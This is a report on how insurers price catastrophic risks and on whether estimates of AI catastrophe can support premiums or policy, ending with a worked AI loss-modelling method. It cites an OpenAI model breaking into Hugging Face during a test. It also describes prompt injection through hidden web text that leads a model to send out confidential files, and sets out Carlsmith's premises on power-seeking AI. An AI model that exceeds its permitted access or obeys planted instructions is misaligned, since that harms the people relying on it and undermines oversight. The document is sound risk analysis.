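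ANI corrects such an error by putting about three-quarters of each premium in a reserve, holding it for ten years, and then refunding part of what it has not needed for claims. In 2018 it returned 92% of the reserve premiums from 2008. An insurer with little data can start with a cautious price if customers know they will get much of the money back.

Nuclear premiums contain almost no information about the worst accidents because American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) caps its payout. The cap was $60 million in 1957, or $546 million in 2019 prices. It was $450 million by 2019, and the American Nuclear Society now gives it as $500 million. If two reactors each had a 1 in 400 chance of an accident that exceeded the cap, ANI should charge both the same, even if one accident would cost $1 billion and the other $500 billion. A fund that all reactor owners pay into covers costs above the cap, and the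 Price-Anderson Act limits the industry's liability beyond that.

### Terrorist attacks

Before September 11, 2001, US insurers usually covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. Trout reports that earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars but did little to change this practice. The September 11 attacks caused about $80 billion of damage. Insurers paid $32.5 billion of that, more than they had paid for any earlier event.

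After the September 11 attacks, insurers quickly excluded terrorism or charged far more to cover it. O'Hare Airport in Chicago had to pay over 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. The increase presumably reflected both a new view of the danger and a shortage of capital after the huge loss, so the new price can't be treated as an estimate of the risk alone. Several companies also left American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) because they feared an attack on a reactor. ANI still covers terrorism because the federal government reinsures that cover under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act.

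Modelling firms then began to sell terrorism models. These have the same parts as a hurricane model, and engineers can build most of them. They can calculate how much damage a truck bomb of a given size would do to buildings 50 or 200 metres away, and insurers know what those buildings are worth. The event set is the weak part because there is no long record of attacks to fit it to. Modellers list possible targets and weapons, then ask terrorism specialists which ones attackers would choose and how often they would succeed.

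A model that estimates frequency poorly can still help an insurer control accumulation, the amount it could lose in a single event. Suppose a bomb outside an office tower would cost an insurer $400 million. If one specialist puts the yearly chance at 1 in 500 and another at 1 in 50,000, the average annual loss is either $800,000 or $8,000, which is too wide a range to set a price. But the insurer can still use the $400 million estimate by refusing to sell more policies near the tower until it could survive that loss.

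Attackers also respond to precautions. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* lists randomness first among the conditions for insuring a risk, and a terrorist's choice of target is not random. If guards at one tower send the attackers to another, a discount is fair to the first owner, but the guards may not save money for an insurer that covers both towers.

Trout finds some evidence that insurers now charge different rates to different sectors. Underwriters reportedly distrust the models but consider them better than nothing. No attack on the scale of September 11 has hit the United States since, so the prices remain largely untested.

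### Pandemics

Life insurers had planned for a pandemic before COVID-19. They and their reinsurers use records of past epidemics and models of how disease spreads to estimate extra deaths, and Europe's Solvency II rules require them to hold capital against a pandemic. According to Trout, they came through COVID-19 fairly well. Their losses could have been larger, because COVID-19 killed mostly older people, who tend to have less life cover than working parents do, whereas the 1918 influenza killed many young adults.

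Insurers that covered businesses for lost income did much worse. They had not foreseen that governments would close whole sectors for months, or that supply chains would then fail. Many believed that their policies excluded pandemics, but some lost that argument in court because the wording was unclear. The closures also hit every insured restaurant and shop in a region at the same time.

The pandemic also surprised cyber insurers. Criminals exploited public fear and faked official advice, and staff working from home used systems that their employers had not secured. An epidemiological model could have predicted deaths accurately and still missed these losses, because they came from how governments and employers responded to the disease.

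### Cyber attacks

In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. It caused about $3 billion in insured losses, according to Trout, compared with $60 million for WannaCry, an attack the month before. Yet US cyber insurers had a loss ratio of 32.4% that year, lower than in earlier years, and premiums stayed stable until 2019. Trout infers that insurers had priced such attacks successfully.

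For NotPetya's $3 billion loss to fit within a 32.4% loss ratio, the insurers must have earned more than $9 billion in premiums. US cyber insurers earned far less than that in 2017, so most of the loss must have fallen on insurers abroad or on other kinds of policy. The drug company Merck, for example, had a $1.4 billion claim under its property insurance and did not settle the last of it until January 2024. The loss ratio was therefore low partly because cyber insurers had not sold much of the cover that NotPetya triggered. It was also below the 40% that Trout treats as a sign of overpricing, so it isn't clearly a sign of accurate pricing even for the losses that cyber insurers did cover.

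Trout acknowledges that the profits also depend on exclusions and on sublimits, lower caps for particular kinds of loss. A $10 million policy might pay only $1 million if a supplier's computers fail. The SolarWinds attack of 2020, which reached government and business networks through a software update, was largely uninsured. Insurers did pay when a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed computers worldwide in 2024, but the insured loss was between $400 million and $1.5 billion, and early reports showed no substantial rise in premiums.

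The evidence is better for medium-sized losses. Among insurers that wrote the largest and most complex cyber policies from 2015 to 2017, only about 5% had loss ratios above 100%. Even the worst-hit rarely exceeded about 130% and typically recovered within a year or two. Trout notes that these totals are weak evidence of whether insurers can tell careful customers from careless ones.

Loss ratios jumped in 2020 and 2021. Trout blames the pandemic and points out that the ratios later fell. That is plausible, but ransomware gangs were expanding anyway, and insurers responded to the losses by raising their prices, which reduces loss ratios whatever caused the claims.

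Estimates of the losses from a cyber catastrophe vary widely. For the United States, a 2019 study put insured losses at $23.8 billion in selected scenarios, and a 2023 study put the 1-in-250-year insured loss at $30 billion. Two other studies put the total cost to the economy over five years above $1 trillion. Trout argues that adjusting for what each study measured may shrink the differences to a factor of ten or less. That seems fair, but in the earlier four-event example, a tenfold increase in the cost of the rarest event more than tripled the average annual loss. Claims data can't yet narrow the range, because NotPetya cost only a tenth of the 1-in-250-year estimate.

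### Are recognised risks priced well?

Trout sorts the risks from these four kinds of disaster into "known unknowns", which insurers recognise but cannot measure well, and "unknown unknowns", which they have not considered. Trout puts reactor accidents, large cyber attacks and pandemic deaths in the first group, and the scale of September 11 and the side effects of COVID-19 in the second.

Trout classifies risks as recognised or unrecognised after the losses have occurred. Insurers knew about terrorism in 2000 but charged nothing for it. Life insurers modelled pandemics, while business insurers overlooked them. Hurricane modellers knew before Katrina that storms cause floods. Trout also attributes the cyber losses of 2020 and 2021 to unforeseen effects of the pandemic, and so still counts cyber insurance as a success. If every costly surprise counts as an unrecognised risk, almost no evidence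 could disprove the rule that insurers price recognised risks well.

Insurers have done fairly well where they noticed a danger in a particular kind of policy, charged for it explicitly and capped what they would pay. The cap matters at least as much as the price. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) and the cyber insurers stayed profitable partly because they never promised to cover the most extreme losses, so their records are not evidence that they can price those losses.

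The records also come from the insurers that stayed in the market. ANI had 58 member companies in 1998 and 23 in 2019. Mergers and changes in ANI's business explain part of the fall, but some members left over terrorism and one left after the Fukushima accident in Japan. The share of the risk that members keep instead of passing to reinsurers rose from 31% to 66%, which Trout takes as a sign of growing confidence. But the companies most worried about the danger are the most likely to leave, so those that remain may be the most optimistic. Together they also offer less cover in real terms than the pool did in 1957.

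Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to benefit commercially if people believe insurers can handle AI. The paper discloses this and says the company did not fund the research. It also fairly points out, in the insurers' defence, that governments, markets and other businesses failed to foresee September 11 and the pandemic lockdowns too.

### Which record AI most resembles

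AI losses would spread most like cyber losses. CrowdStrike's update caused losses at many companies at once, as insurers fear a shared AI model could, and attackers can exploit AI models as they do other software. Some of cyber insurers' methods should also work for AI. Cyber insurers often require customers to use multi-factor authentication, and Trout suggests that they could require AI vendors to protect against prompt injection, in which hidden text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Trout accepts that premiums may otherwise depend on crude measures such as a company's size and sector. Such premiums would discourage companies from using AI widely but would not reward them for using it carefully.

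Insurers' pricing of AI risk looks more like their pricing of terrorism before 2001. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* finds that most of the risk from AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, sits in existing policies that neither mention it nor charge for it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different questions, so the comparison is loose. Still, public warnings about AI will not help a property insurer that hasn't noticed the risk in its own policies, just as life insurers' pandemic models did not help the companies that insured restaurants.

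Frontier developers are more like reactor owners, because there are only a few and an insurer could inspect each one. But developers replace their models within months, while a reactor keeps roughly the same design for decades, so an inspection of a developer goes out of date quickly. A flaw in one model can also affect all its customers, whereas an accident at one reactor does not set off accidents at the others.

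The NRC's study of near misses may be the most useful precedent for insuring AI developers, because it used more common failures to learn about rare disasters. It depended on detailed reports from plant operators, and AI developers could in principle supply similar reports. It also depended on engineers knowing which pumps, valves and power supplies had to fail, and in what order, before a fire or a lost instrument led to a damaged core. Nobody has a comparably tested account of how a minor AI failure could lead to a catastrophe, so an insurer could count near misses but would have little basis for estimating how close each one came to catastrophe.

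## Where probabilities of AI catastrophe come from and how far they can be trusted

There is no tested account of how an AI failure could grow into a catastrophe, so people who estimate the probability of such a catastrophe have to rely on judgement. Some answer surveys or enter forecasting tournaments, and a few break the question into steps, estimate the probability of each, and multiply the results. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by well-known figures, ranging from under 0.01% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy).

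### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Each participant received one of three questions about extinction, assigned at random. The most general question asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers.

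Another version of the question covered only catastrophes that happen because humans cannot control AI. That is one of several ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together, yet the median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the general version. About 51% of people gave at least 10% on this version, compared with 47% on the general one. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, that small difference was enough to double the median.

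Wording had a much larger effect elsewhere in the survey. Participants gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. The two events are nearly the same, and Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap.

The public's estimates are even easier to sway. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, describes an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute. When the institute asked college graduates for a percentage, their median estimate for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2%. When it then told people that the chance of being killed by lightning is 1 in 300,000 and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

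Results also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event a version of the general question, and the median answer fell in the 40% to 60% band. People who attend a talk on extinction are presumably more worried than most. Grace and colleagues checked for this problem and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but that check can't easily show whether worried researchers were more likely to reply.

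The 2023 answers are also old for such a fast-moving field. The survey's organisers ran another round in 2024, but its results were still unpublished in October 2025, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey, which found that more than half of AI researchers favour slowing or stopping frontier development. This policy preference doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is.

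In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 AI models the general question for *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. The models' agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right, because they learned from much of the same text. They referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations. People copy each other too. As titotal points out, if one prominent thinker says 5%, others may settle near 5% and make it look like a consensus.

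### Tournaments and expert panels

Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on events such as elections and wars. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a months-long tournament for 88 of them and a group of experts on AI and other dangers. Participants argued with one another and earned money for persuading others. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%.

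Estimates varied widely within each group as well as between them. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports that the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. A quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure close to zero. Few people changed their minds. In 2023 the institute tried again with 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* attributes much of their disagreement to differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

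Neither group is clearly more reliable. The experts may have been unusually worried to begin with. Of them, 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long campaigned on AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. But the superforecasters were worse at predicting AI progress. On average, they gave a 9.7% probability to AI advances that then happened, while the experts gave 24.6%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, an entry on a machine-written reference site. This weakens any low estimate of catastrophe risk that assumed slow progress, but the risk also depends on whether people could control very capable AI once it existed, which these forecasts didn't test.

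The institute now surveys a standing panel, and its questions separate these two issues. Between May and June 2026 it asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Forecasters answered once on the assumption that AI progress by 2030 is slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, and once on the assumption that it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical work. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for the experts:

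| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median probability of a catastrophe of this size by 2100 was 12%, without any assumption about the speed of progress. The comparison is rough because the panels differ, but four years of rapid advances do not seem to have made experts much more pessimistic about this outcome.

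In 2026 the panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert's estimate was 62% and the median superforecaster's was 70%. Superforecasters therefore don't always give lower probabilities of AI harm than experts do, although in 2022 they doubted that the harm would go as far as extinction.

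### Statements by individual experts

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in support of a colleague who had resigned in protest. He said that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that he also said the risk from current models was low. He was worried about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, which might arise once AI systems help to build their own successors.

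Hubinger's estimate is more precise than most because it specifies an event and a deadline. Even so, Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger correctly but then misdescribed the figure as the chance that AI destroys humanity by 2030. If the risk were 10% by 2030, the risk by 2036 would presumably be much higher. Shendruk's main criticism, that no data support the number, still stands.

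Other well-known estimates have no time frame. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and that Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%.

The word "doom" also covers different events. Lists of estimates often give 46% for Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher. His 2023 post *My views on "doom"* gives that figure as the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI. It puts the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that most humans die in those ten years at 20%. Any of the three could be reported as his probability of doom. In September 2026, Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic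 researcher's human extinction warning*). Readers could take "meaningful risk" to mean anything from 1% to 50%.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In the 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to make such a judgement easier to examine by dividing one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise assuming that all the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the chance that every premise is true.

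| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands what it could gain from power | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| AI that never seeks power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that does but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some AI in use seeks power in this way and does more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
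| The problem grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's result, about 5%, is very sensitive to the probabilities assigned to his premises. Setting every premise at 50% would give 1.6%, and setting every premise at 90% would give 53%. Several reviewers assigned their own probabilities. The philosopher David Thorstad arrived at 0.00002%, and Nate Soares, who runs an AI safety institute, at more than 77%. Using the same model showed the reviewers where they disagreed, but it did not bring their estimates closer together.

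In 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% without publishing new values for the premises. Faster AI progress alone could not justify that. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert on the 2026 panel expects artificial general intelligence by 2050, so the first premise looks more likely than it did. But even if it were certain, the overall estimate would rise only to 7.9% with the other premises unchanged, so Carlsmith must also have become more pessimistic about at least one of them.

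A long chain of premises can make an event look less likely than it is. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave each a 50% chance. Multiplying them gave about 2%, but Trump won the nomination. As titotal explains, Silver probably overlooked how closely the stages were connected, since a candidate who survives the first few is stronger than expected and more likely to survive the rest. Carlsmith's probabilities allow for this in principle, because each assumes the earlier steps have happened, but it is hard to imagine a world in which four alarming things have already gone wrong and estimate how likely the fifth would be there.

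Carlsmith's total also covers only one route. It leaves out, for instance, people who deliberately use AI to make a biological weapon.

### What an average can hide

Carlsmith gave each of the six premises a single probability, but most people would be unsure of the right number. Suppose someone thinks each premise's probability is equally likely to be 30% or 90%, and that learning one would reveal nothing about the others. The average for each premise is 60%, and multiplying the six averages gives 4.7%.

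There are 64 equally likely combinations of high and low values. In 42 of them the risk is 2% or less, and in one it is 53%. The seven combinations with at least five high values account for more than half of the 4.7% average. This person should therefore think the risk is probably 2% or less, even though the average is nearly 5%. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used the same kind of reasoning in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) to show that humanity could well be alone in the galaxy even if the average estimate suggests many civilisations. Others have since applied it to Carlsmith's premises and concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world.

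That conclusion matters most to someone who can still investigate, because if the true risk is either tiny or enormous, learning which it is would be very valuable. A government that must decide today should still use the average if it wants to weigh expected harm against cost, as an insurer would when calculating an average annual loss.

The conclusion also depends heavily on the premises being unrelated. Suppose all six depend on one unknown fact, such as how hard it is to control advanced AI, and are equally likely to be all 30% or all 90%. The risk is then either 0.07% or 53%, and its average rises from 4.7% to 27%, even though each premise still averages 60%. Nobody knows how strongly the real premises are connected, so a more careful treatment of uncertainty could raise or lower the estimate.

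### The case against using the numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these estimates. Unlike a gambler, a state that restricts what companies and citizens may do has to give reasons that a sceptic could accept, and they see only three ways to justify a probability.

One way to estimate a probability is to count past events of the same kind, which statisticians call a reference class. A car insurer can look at thousands of similar drivers. Extinction by AI has no reference class, and proposed substitutes, such as the extinction of animals or the industrial revolution, are very weak evidence about whether people would lose control of a superintelligent machine. Even plentiful data may not be enough. In an example from titotal, researchers had recorded over 13,000 terrorist attacks, and the number of deaths per attack followed a regular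 pattern. Extending that pattern to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism within 50 years. But the pattern was seen across only three powers of ten in the number of deaths, and the estimate extends it across another seven, so a slight bend in the curve would change the answer a thousandfold.

Another way to estimate a probability is to calculate it from a tested theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to estimate how often larger ones happen and how large one must be to ruin agriculture worldwide. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how governments respond, and no comparable theory exists for either.

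The remaining source is personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record, which might otherwise be a reason to trust a forecaster, can't show skill on very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability, and another who does too but never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly. By one common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. They conclude that a habit of overestimating rare events is "simply empirically undetectable".

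That claim is too strong. The number is so large because it comes from averaging scores over all events, nearly all of which are irrelevant. Someone could instead check only the events to which a forecaster gave a 1% chance. If the true chance of each is one in a million, almost certainly none of 300 such events will occur, whereas if it is 1%, the chance that none occur is about 5%. A few hundred well-chosen forecasts would therefore expose a gross exaggeration. But nobody can find 300 events that resemble human extinction by AI, so this argument too depends mostly on the lack of a reference class.

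Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Some scoring rules also push estimates up, because a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but they don't show how large the error is.

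### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

Defenders of forecasting answer that stating probabilities as numbers makes forecasters accountable. A commentator who calls a war "a distinct possibility" can hardly be proved wrong. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined estimate that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, less than two weeks before the invasion. Readers could watch the estimate change and later compare it with what happened.

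Forecasts about AI can also be tested this way when the deadline is near. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for that year's benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) were mostly accurate. Three-quarters of those forecasters also gave more than a 10% chance that AI as capable as people would lead to extremely bad outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* found that the expert panel did less well, with its members mostly underestimating near-term results. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such forecasts are useful but deny that skill at predicting test scores carries over to predicting extinction, and there is no evidence yet that it does.

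A second reply is that a government that refuses to name a probability still acts on one. US regulators value a life at $10 million, which makes the lives of 340 million Americans worth about $3.4 quadrillion. By that measure, a rule that costs $10 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 340,000. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the reduction would be smaller than that.

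Narayanan and Kapoor object that this reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slim chance of an infinite reward should persuade people to believe in God. If the stakes are large enough, the calculation can justify almost any rule. It does at least show that a government needs to know how much a particular rule would reduce the risk. A government can't work that out from a total probability of doom, whether that is 1% or 50%.

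The total also includes a guess about what governments will do. Some members of the expert panel gave lower figures because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. If a government cited those low figures as a reason not to pass such laws, it would remove one of the reasons the figures were low.

Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is small, or that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" it, as the two claim. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the burden of proof lies with those who want to limit other people's freedom. That is a respectable political principle, but someone who thinks AI companies are endangering everyone else could just as well place the burden on the companies.

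They advise preferring policies that would help across a wide range of probabilities, including very low ones. Researchers such as Andrew Lohn have also worked on ways to decide without probabilities at all. The advice is sensible, but it gives little guidance on whether to adopt an expensive rule that would be well worth having if the risk is 10% but a mistake if it is one in a million.

### From a probability to a premium

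Comparisons between risks are more reliable than the individual figures. If a forecaster exaggerates every danger tenfold, the ratio between any two of them stays the same. The median expert on the 2026 panel attributed about two-thirds of this century's risk of global catastrophe to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. A bias that applies only to AI would still distort those shares, but either share would justify putting AI near the top of a list of concerns.

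Rough numbers can also support a decision to fund research. The mathematician Gowers (2026) notes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million. The 0.1% is hypothetical, but the research would cost so little by comparison that a far smaller effect would justify it. Researchers can use Carlsmith's premises to choose what to study. If experiments showed that the third premise, on the difficulty of building safe systems, should have a probability of 20% instead of 40%, his estimate would fall by half.

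To price a policy for the next 12 months, an insurer needs the probability of a loss in that period, which Hubinger's statement doesn't include. If the risk in the statement were spread evenly over the decade, it would come to about 1% a year, but Hubinger considers current models fairly safe, so most of the danger must lie in later years. The statement also doesn't include a range of losses or identify an insured party.

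The panel's forecast of a smaller disaster comes closer to what an insurer needs. It gives a 62% chance of one by the end of 2050, or about 4% a year if the risk is constant. If the disaster were an accident that killed 50 people, it would cost $500 million at $10 million a life, and the average annual loss would be $20 million. If it were a cyberattack that did $100 billion of damage, the average annual loss would be $4 billion. The forecast doesn't show how likely each event is or which companies' policies would cover the loss. To find that out, an insurer has to build scenarios that trace each event to particular victims and contracts.

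## How to build an insurance loss model for AI

A loss model replaces a single probability, such as the expert panel's 62%, with a list of scenarios, each with its own yearly frequency, victims and cost. An insurer can then calculate the same measures it uses for hurricanes, and anyone who doubts the result can say which frequency or cost they would change.

### From a faulty update to a claim

An AI loss model needs the same four parts as a hurricane model. The events fall into three broad groups: a widely shared AI model fails, people misuse an AI model, or an AI model acts outside its operators' control. The exposure data list which insured businesses depend on the AI model and what they use it for. The vulnerability part estimates how much each business would lose. The policy terms then determine how much the insurer pays, as they do for a storm.

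The easiest case to work through is the failure of a model that many businesses share. Three providers account for over 80% of AI deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, so the largest must have more than a quarter. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, and 270 of them take orders through the same model. A faulty update stops the model for 24 hours, and each business loses $20,000 an hour. Each policy covers losses after the first eight hours, up to a limit of $250,000. Each business loses $320,000 in the remaining 16 hours, so the insurer pays the full $250,000 to all 270, a total of $67.5 million.

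The 270 is the hardest of these numbers to find. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum point out in *AI Catastrophe Risk* that an outside scan can show that a company uses Anthropic's model Claude, but can't easily show what for. If half of the 270 businesses only draft emails with the model and lose nothing, the payout falls by half. Insurers can ask customers, but even honest answers soon go out of date because companies change how they use AI so quickly.

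Vulnerability is harder to estimate for AI than for wind, because nobody has a damage curve for a faulty model. One business may switch to another provider within an hour, while another may be unable to carry on because AI has replaced the staff who used to do the work.

The policy terms can be uncertain too, because insurers wrote many of them without AI in mind. For example, hidden text on a web page might trick a company's AI model into sending out confidential files. A cyber policy may cover "unauthorized access to a Computer System", but *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* lists this kind of trick as a case where it is unclear whether such wording applies. A modeller can run the calculation under both readings, but a court may have to decide which is right.

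### CyberCube's six event families

CyberCube sells cyber risk models to insurers. Its existing catalogue describes each cyber catastrophe by the attacker, the attacker's methods, the shared technology that spreads the damage, and the resulting losses. In a 2026 report, Laux and colleagues at CyberCube argue that AI needs a wider scheme because it can cause a loss without an attacker, even when it works as designed. They sort AI events into six families.

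| Family | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Media, regulatory and protected information | A model's design or training data breaks the law | Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books |
| Output generation failure | AI gives a person bad information | Deloitte's partial refund for an Australian government report with invented citations |
| Automated decision failure | AI takes a harmful decision itself | An OpenAI model that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test |
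| AI physical perils | An AI decision injures people or damages property | A $243 million award against Tesla over a fatal crash |
| Adversarial exploitation | Criminals use AI or manipulate it | The theft of about $25.6 million from the engineering firm Arup with deepfaked colleagues on a video call |
| Supply chain and dependency failure | Part of the AI supply chain fails or becomes unavailable | The withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 |

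The report's subtitle describes a framework for "quantifying" AI-driven insurance risk, but the framework consists of categories, without event frequencies or modelled losses. Each insurer has to fill in the grid of the six families against 11 kinds of insurance policy, marking every square as covered, excluded or unclear. CyberCube also gains if insurers conclude that they need a new kind of model.

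A checklist is still worth having, since hurricane modellers went badly wrong on Katrina by leaving out most of the flooding. A modeller might similarly miss an event like the withdrawal of Fable 5, which the US government forced three days after release. Customers had no access until July 1, although nothing had broken. An event set based on past computer outages would not have included the withdrawal.

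Most of the other examples are large claims against one company, not catastrophes in the insurance sense. Accumulation is a danger mainly in the supply chain family, where one event can affect every user of a model, and in parts of the adversarial family, such as malicious software that uses AI to spread. An insurer worried about bankruptcy should model these risks first.

### Methods from nuclear engineering

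AI researchers have borrowed probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how often an event happens. The Rasmussen Report first applied this method on a large scale in 1975, to nuclear reactors. It breaks a rare accident into smaller failures that are easier to study. A fault tree works backwards from the accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, while an event tree traces what might happen after one failure.

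Suppose the provider in the outage example releases 50 updates a year. Its own tests miss a serious fault in 2% of them, and a trial with a few customers then misses 10% of those faults. The fault tree gives 50 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.1 bad releases a year, or one every ten years. If, in the event tree, engineers fix the fault within eight hours 70% of the time and take 24 hours otherwise, a 24-hour outage has a yearly frequency of 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. At $67.5 million an outage, the average annual loss is about $2 million.

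This calculation assumes that the customer trial catches 90% of the faults that the provider's tests missed. If the trial tends to miss the same kinds of faults as the tests, it might catch only 50%, which would raise the average annual loss to about $10 million. Reactor engineers face the same problem when one fire can disable both a pump and its backup.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the nuclear method assumes people can list the ways a system might fail. Reactor engineers can mostly do this, but a general-purpose AI model can fail in ways that nobody listed, partly because its users keep finding new uses for it. The paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, who did not agree on which kind of model suits which AI risk.

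*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a more systematic search for failures. Assessors work through a system's capabilities, its knowledge, its access to tools and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths from each capability to the harms it could cause, and from each harm back to the capabilities it would need. They then assign each risk to a probability band instead of giving it an exact probability. A band may be enough for an insurer to turn a customer away, but if the band ran from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the highest fair premium would be ten times the lowest.

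Other researchers use Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a table of probabilities for every combination of its causes. These can represent shared causes, which are ignored when average probabilities are simply multiplied. Suppose an attacker must complete two steps, and the chance of completing each is 10% without a capable AI model and 50% with one. If half of all attackers have such a model, the average chance for each step is 30%, and multiplying the averages gives 9%. But the model helps with both steps, so the chance of completing both is 1% for attackers without it and 25% for attackers with it, which averages to 13%.

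Some of the researchers who wrote the workshop paper have designed a network of this kind for cyberattacks, to estimate the chance that a threat crosses a level at which someone should act, for instance by pausing a model's release. It includes defences as well as attacks. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that such networks quickly become unwieldy. An effect with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, and where data are scarce, experts have to estimate most of them. A standard network also can't contain loops, such as an attack that leads to better defences, which then change the next attack.

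### Attempts, success and damage

A misuse scenario can be much simpler. Suppose criminals make five serious attempts a year to shut down a large payment network, and each success does $2 billion of insured damage. AI raises their success rate from 0.5% to 1%. If *N* is the number of attempts, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the success rates without and with AI, and *D* is the damage, AI adds

*N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *D* = 5 × 0.005 × $2 billion = $50 million

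to the average annual loss, which doubles from $50 million to $100 million. The next table changes each input tenfold in both directions. For the success rate, it changes the half a percentage point that AI adds.

| Input changed | Low value | High value | Loss added by AI each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 0.5 | 50 | $5 million to $500 million |
| Percentage points added by AI | 0.05 | 5 | $5 million to $500 million |
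| Damage per success | $200 million | $20 billion | $5 million to $500 million |
| All three together | | | $50,000 to $50 billion |

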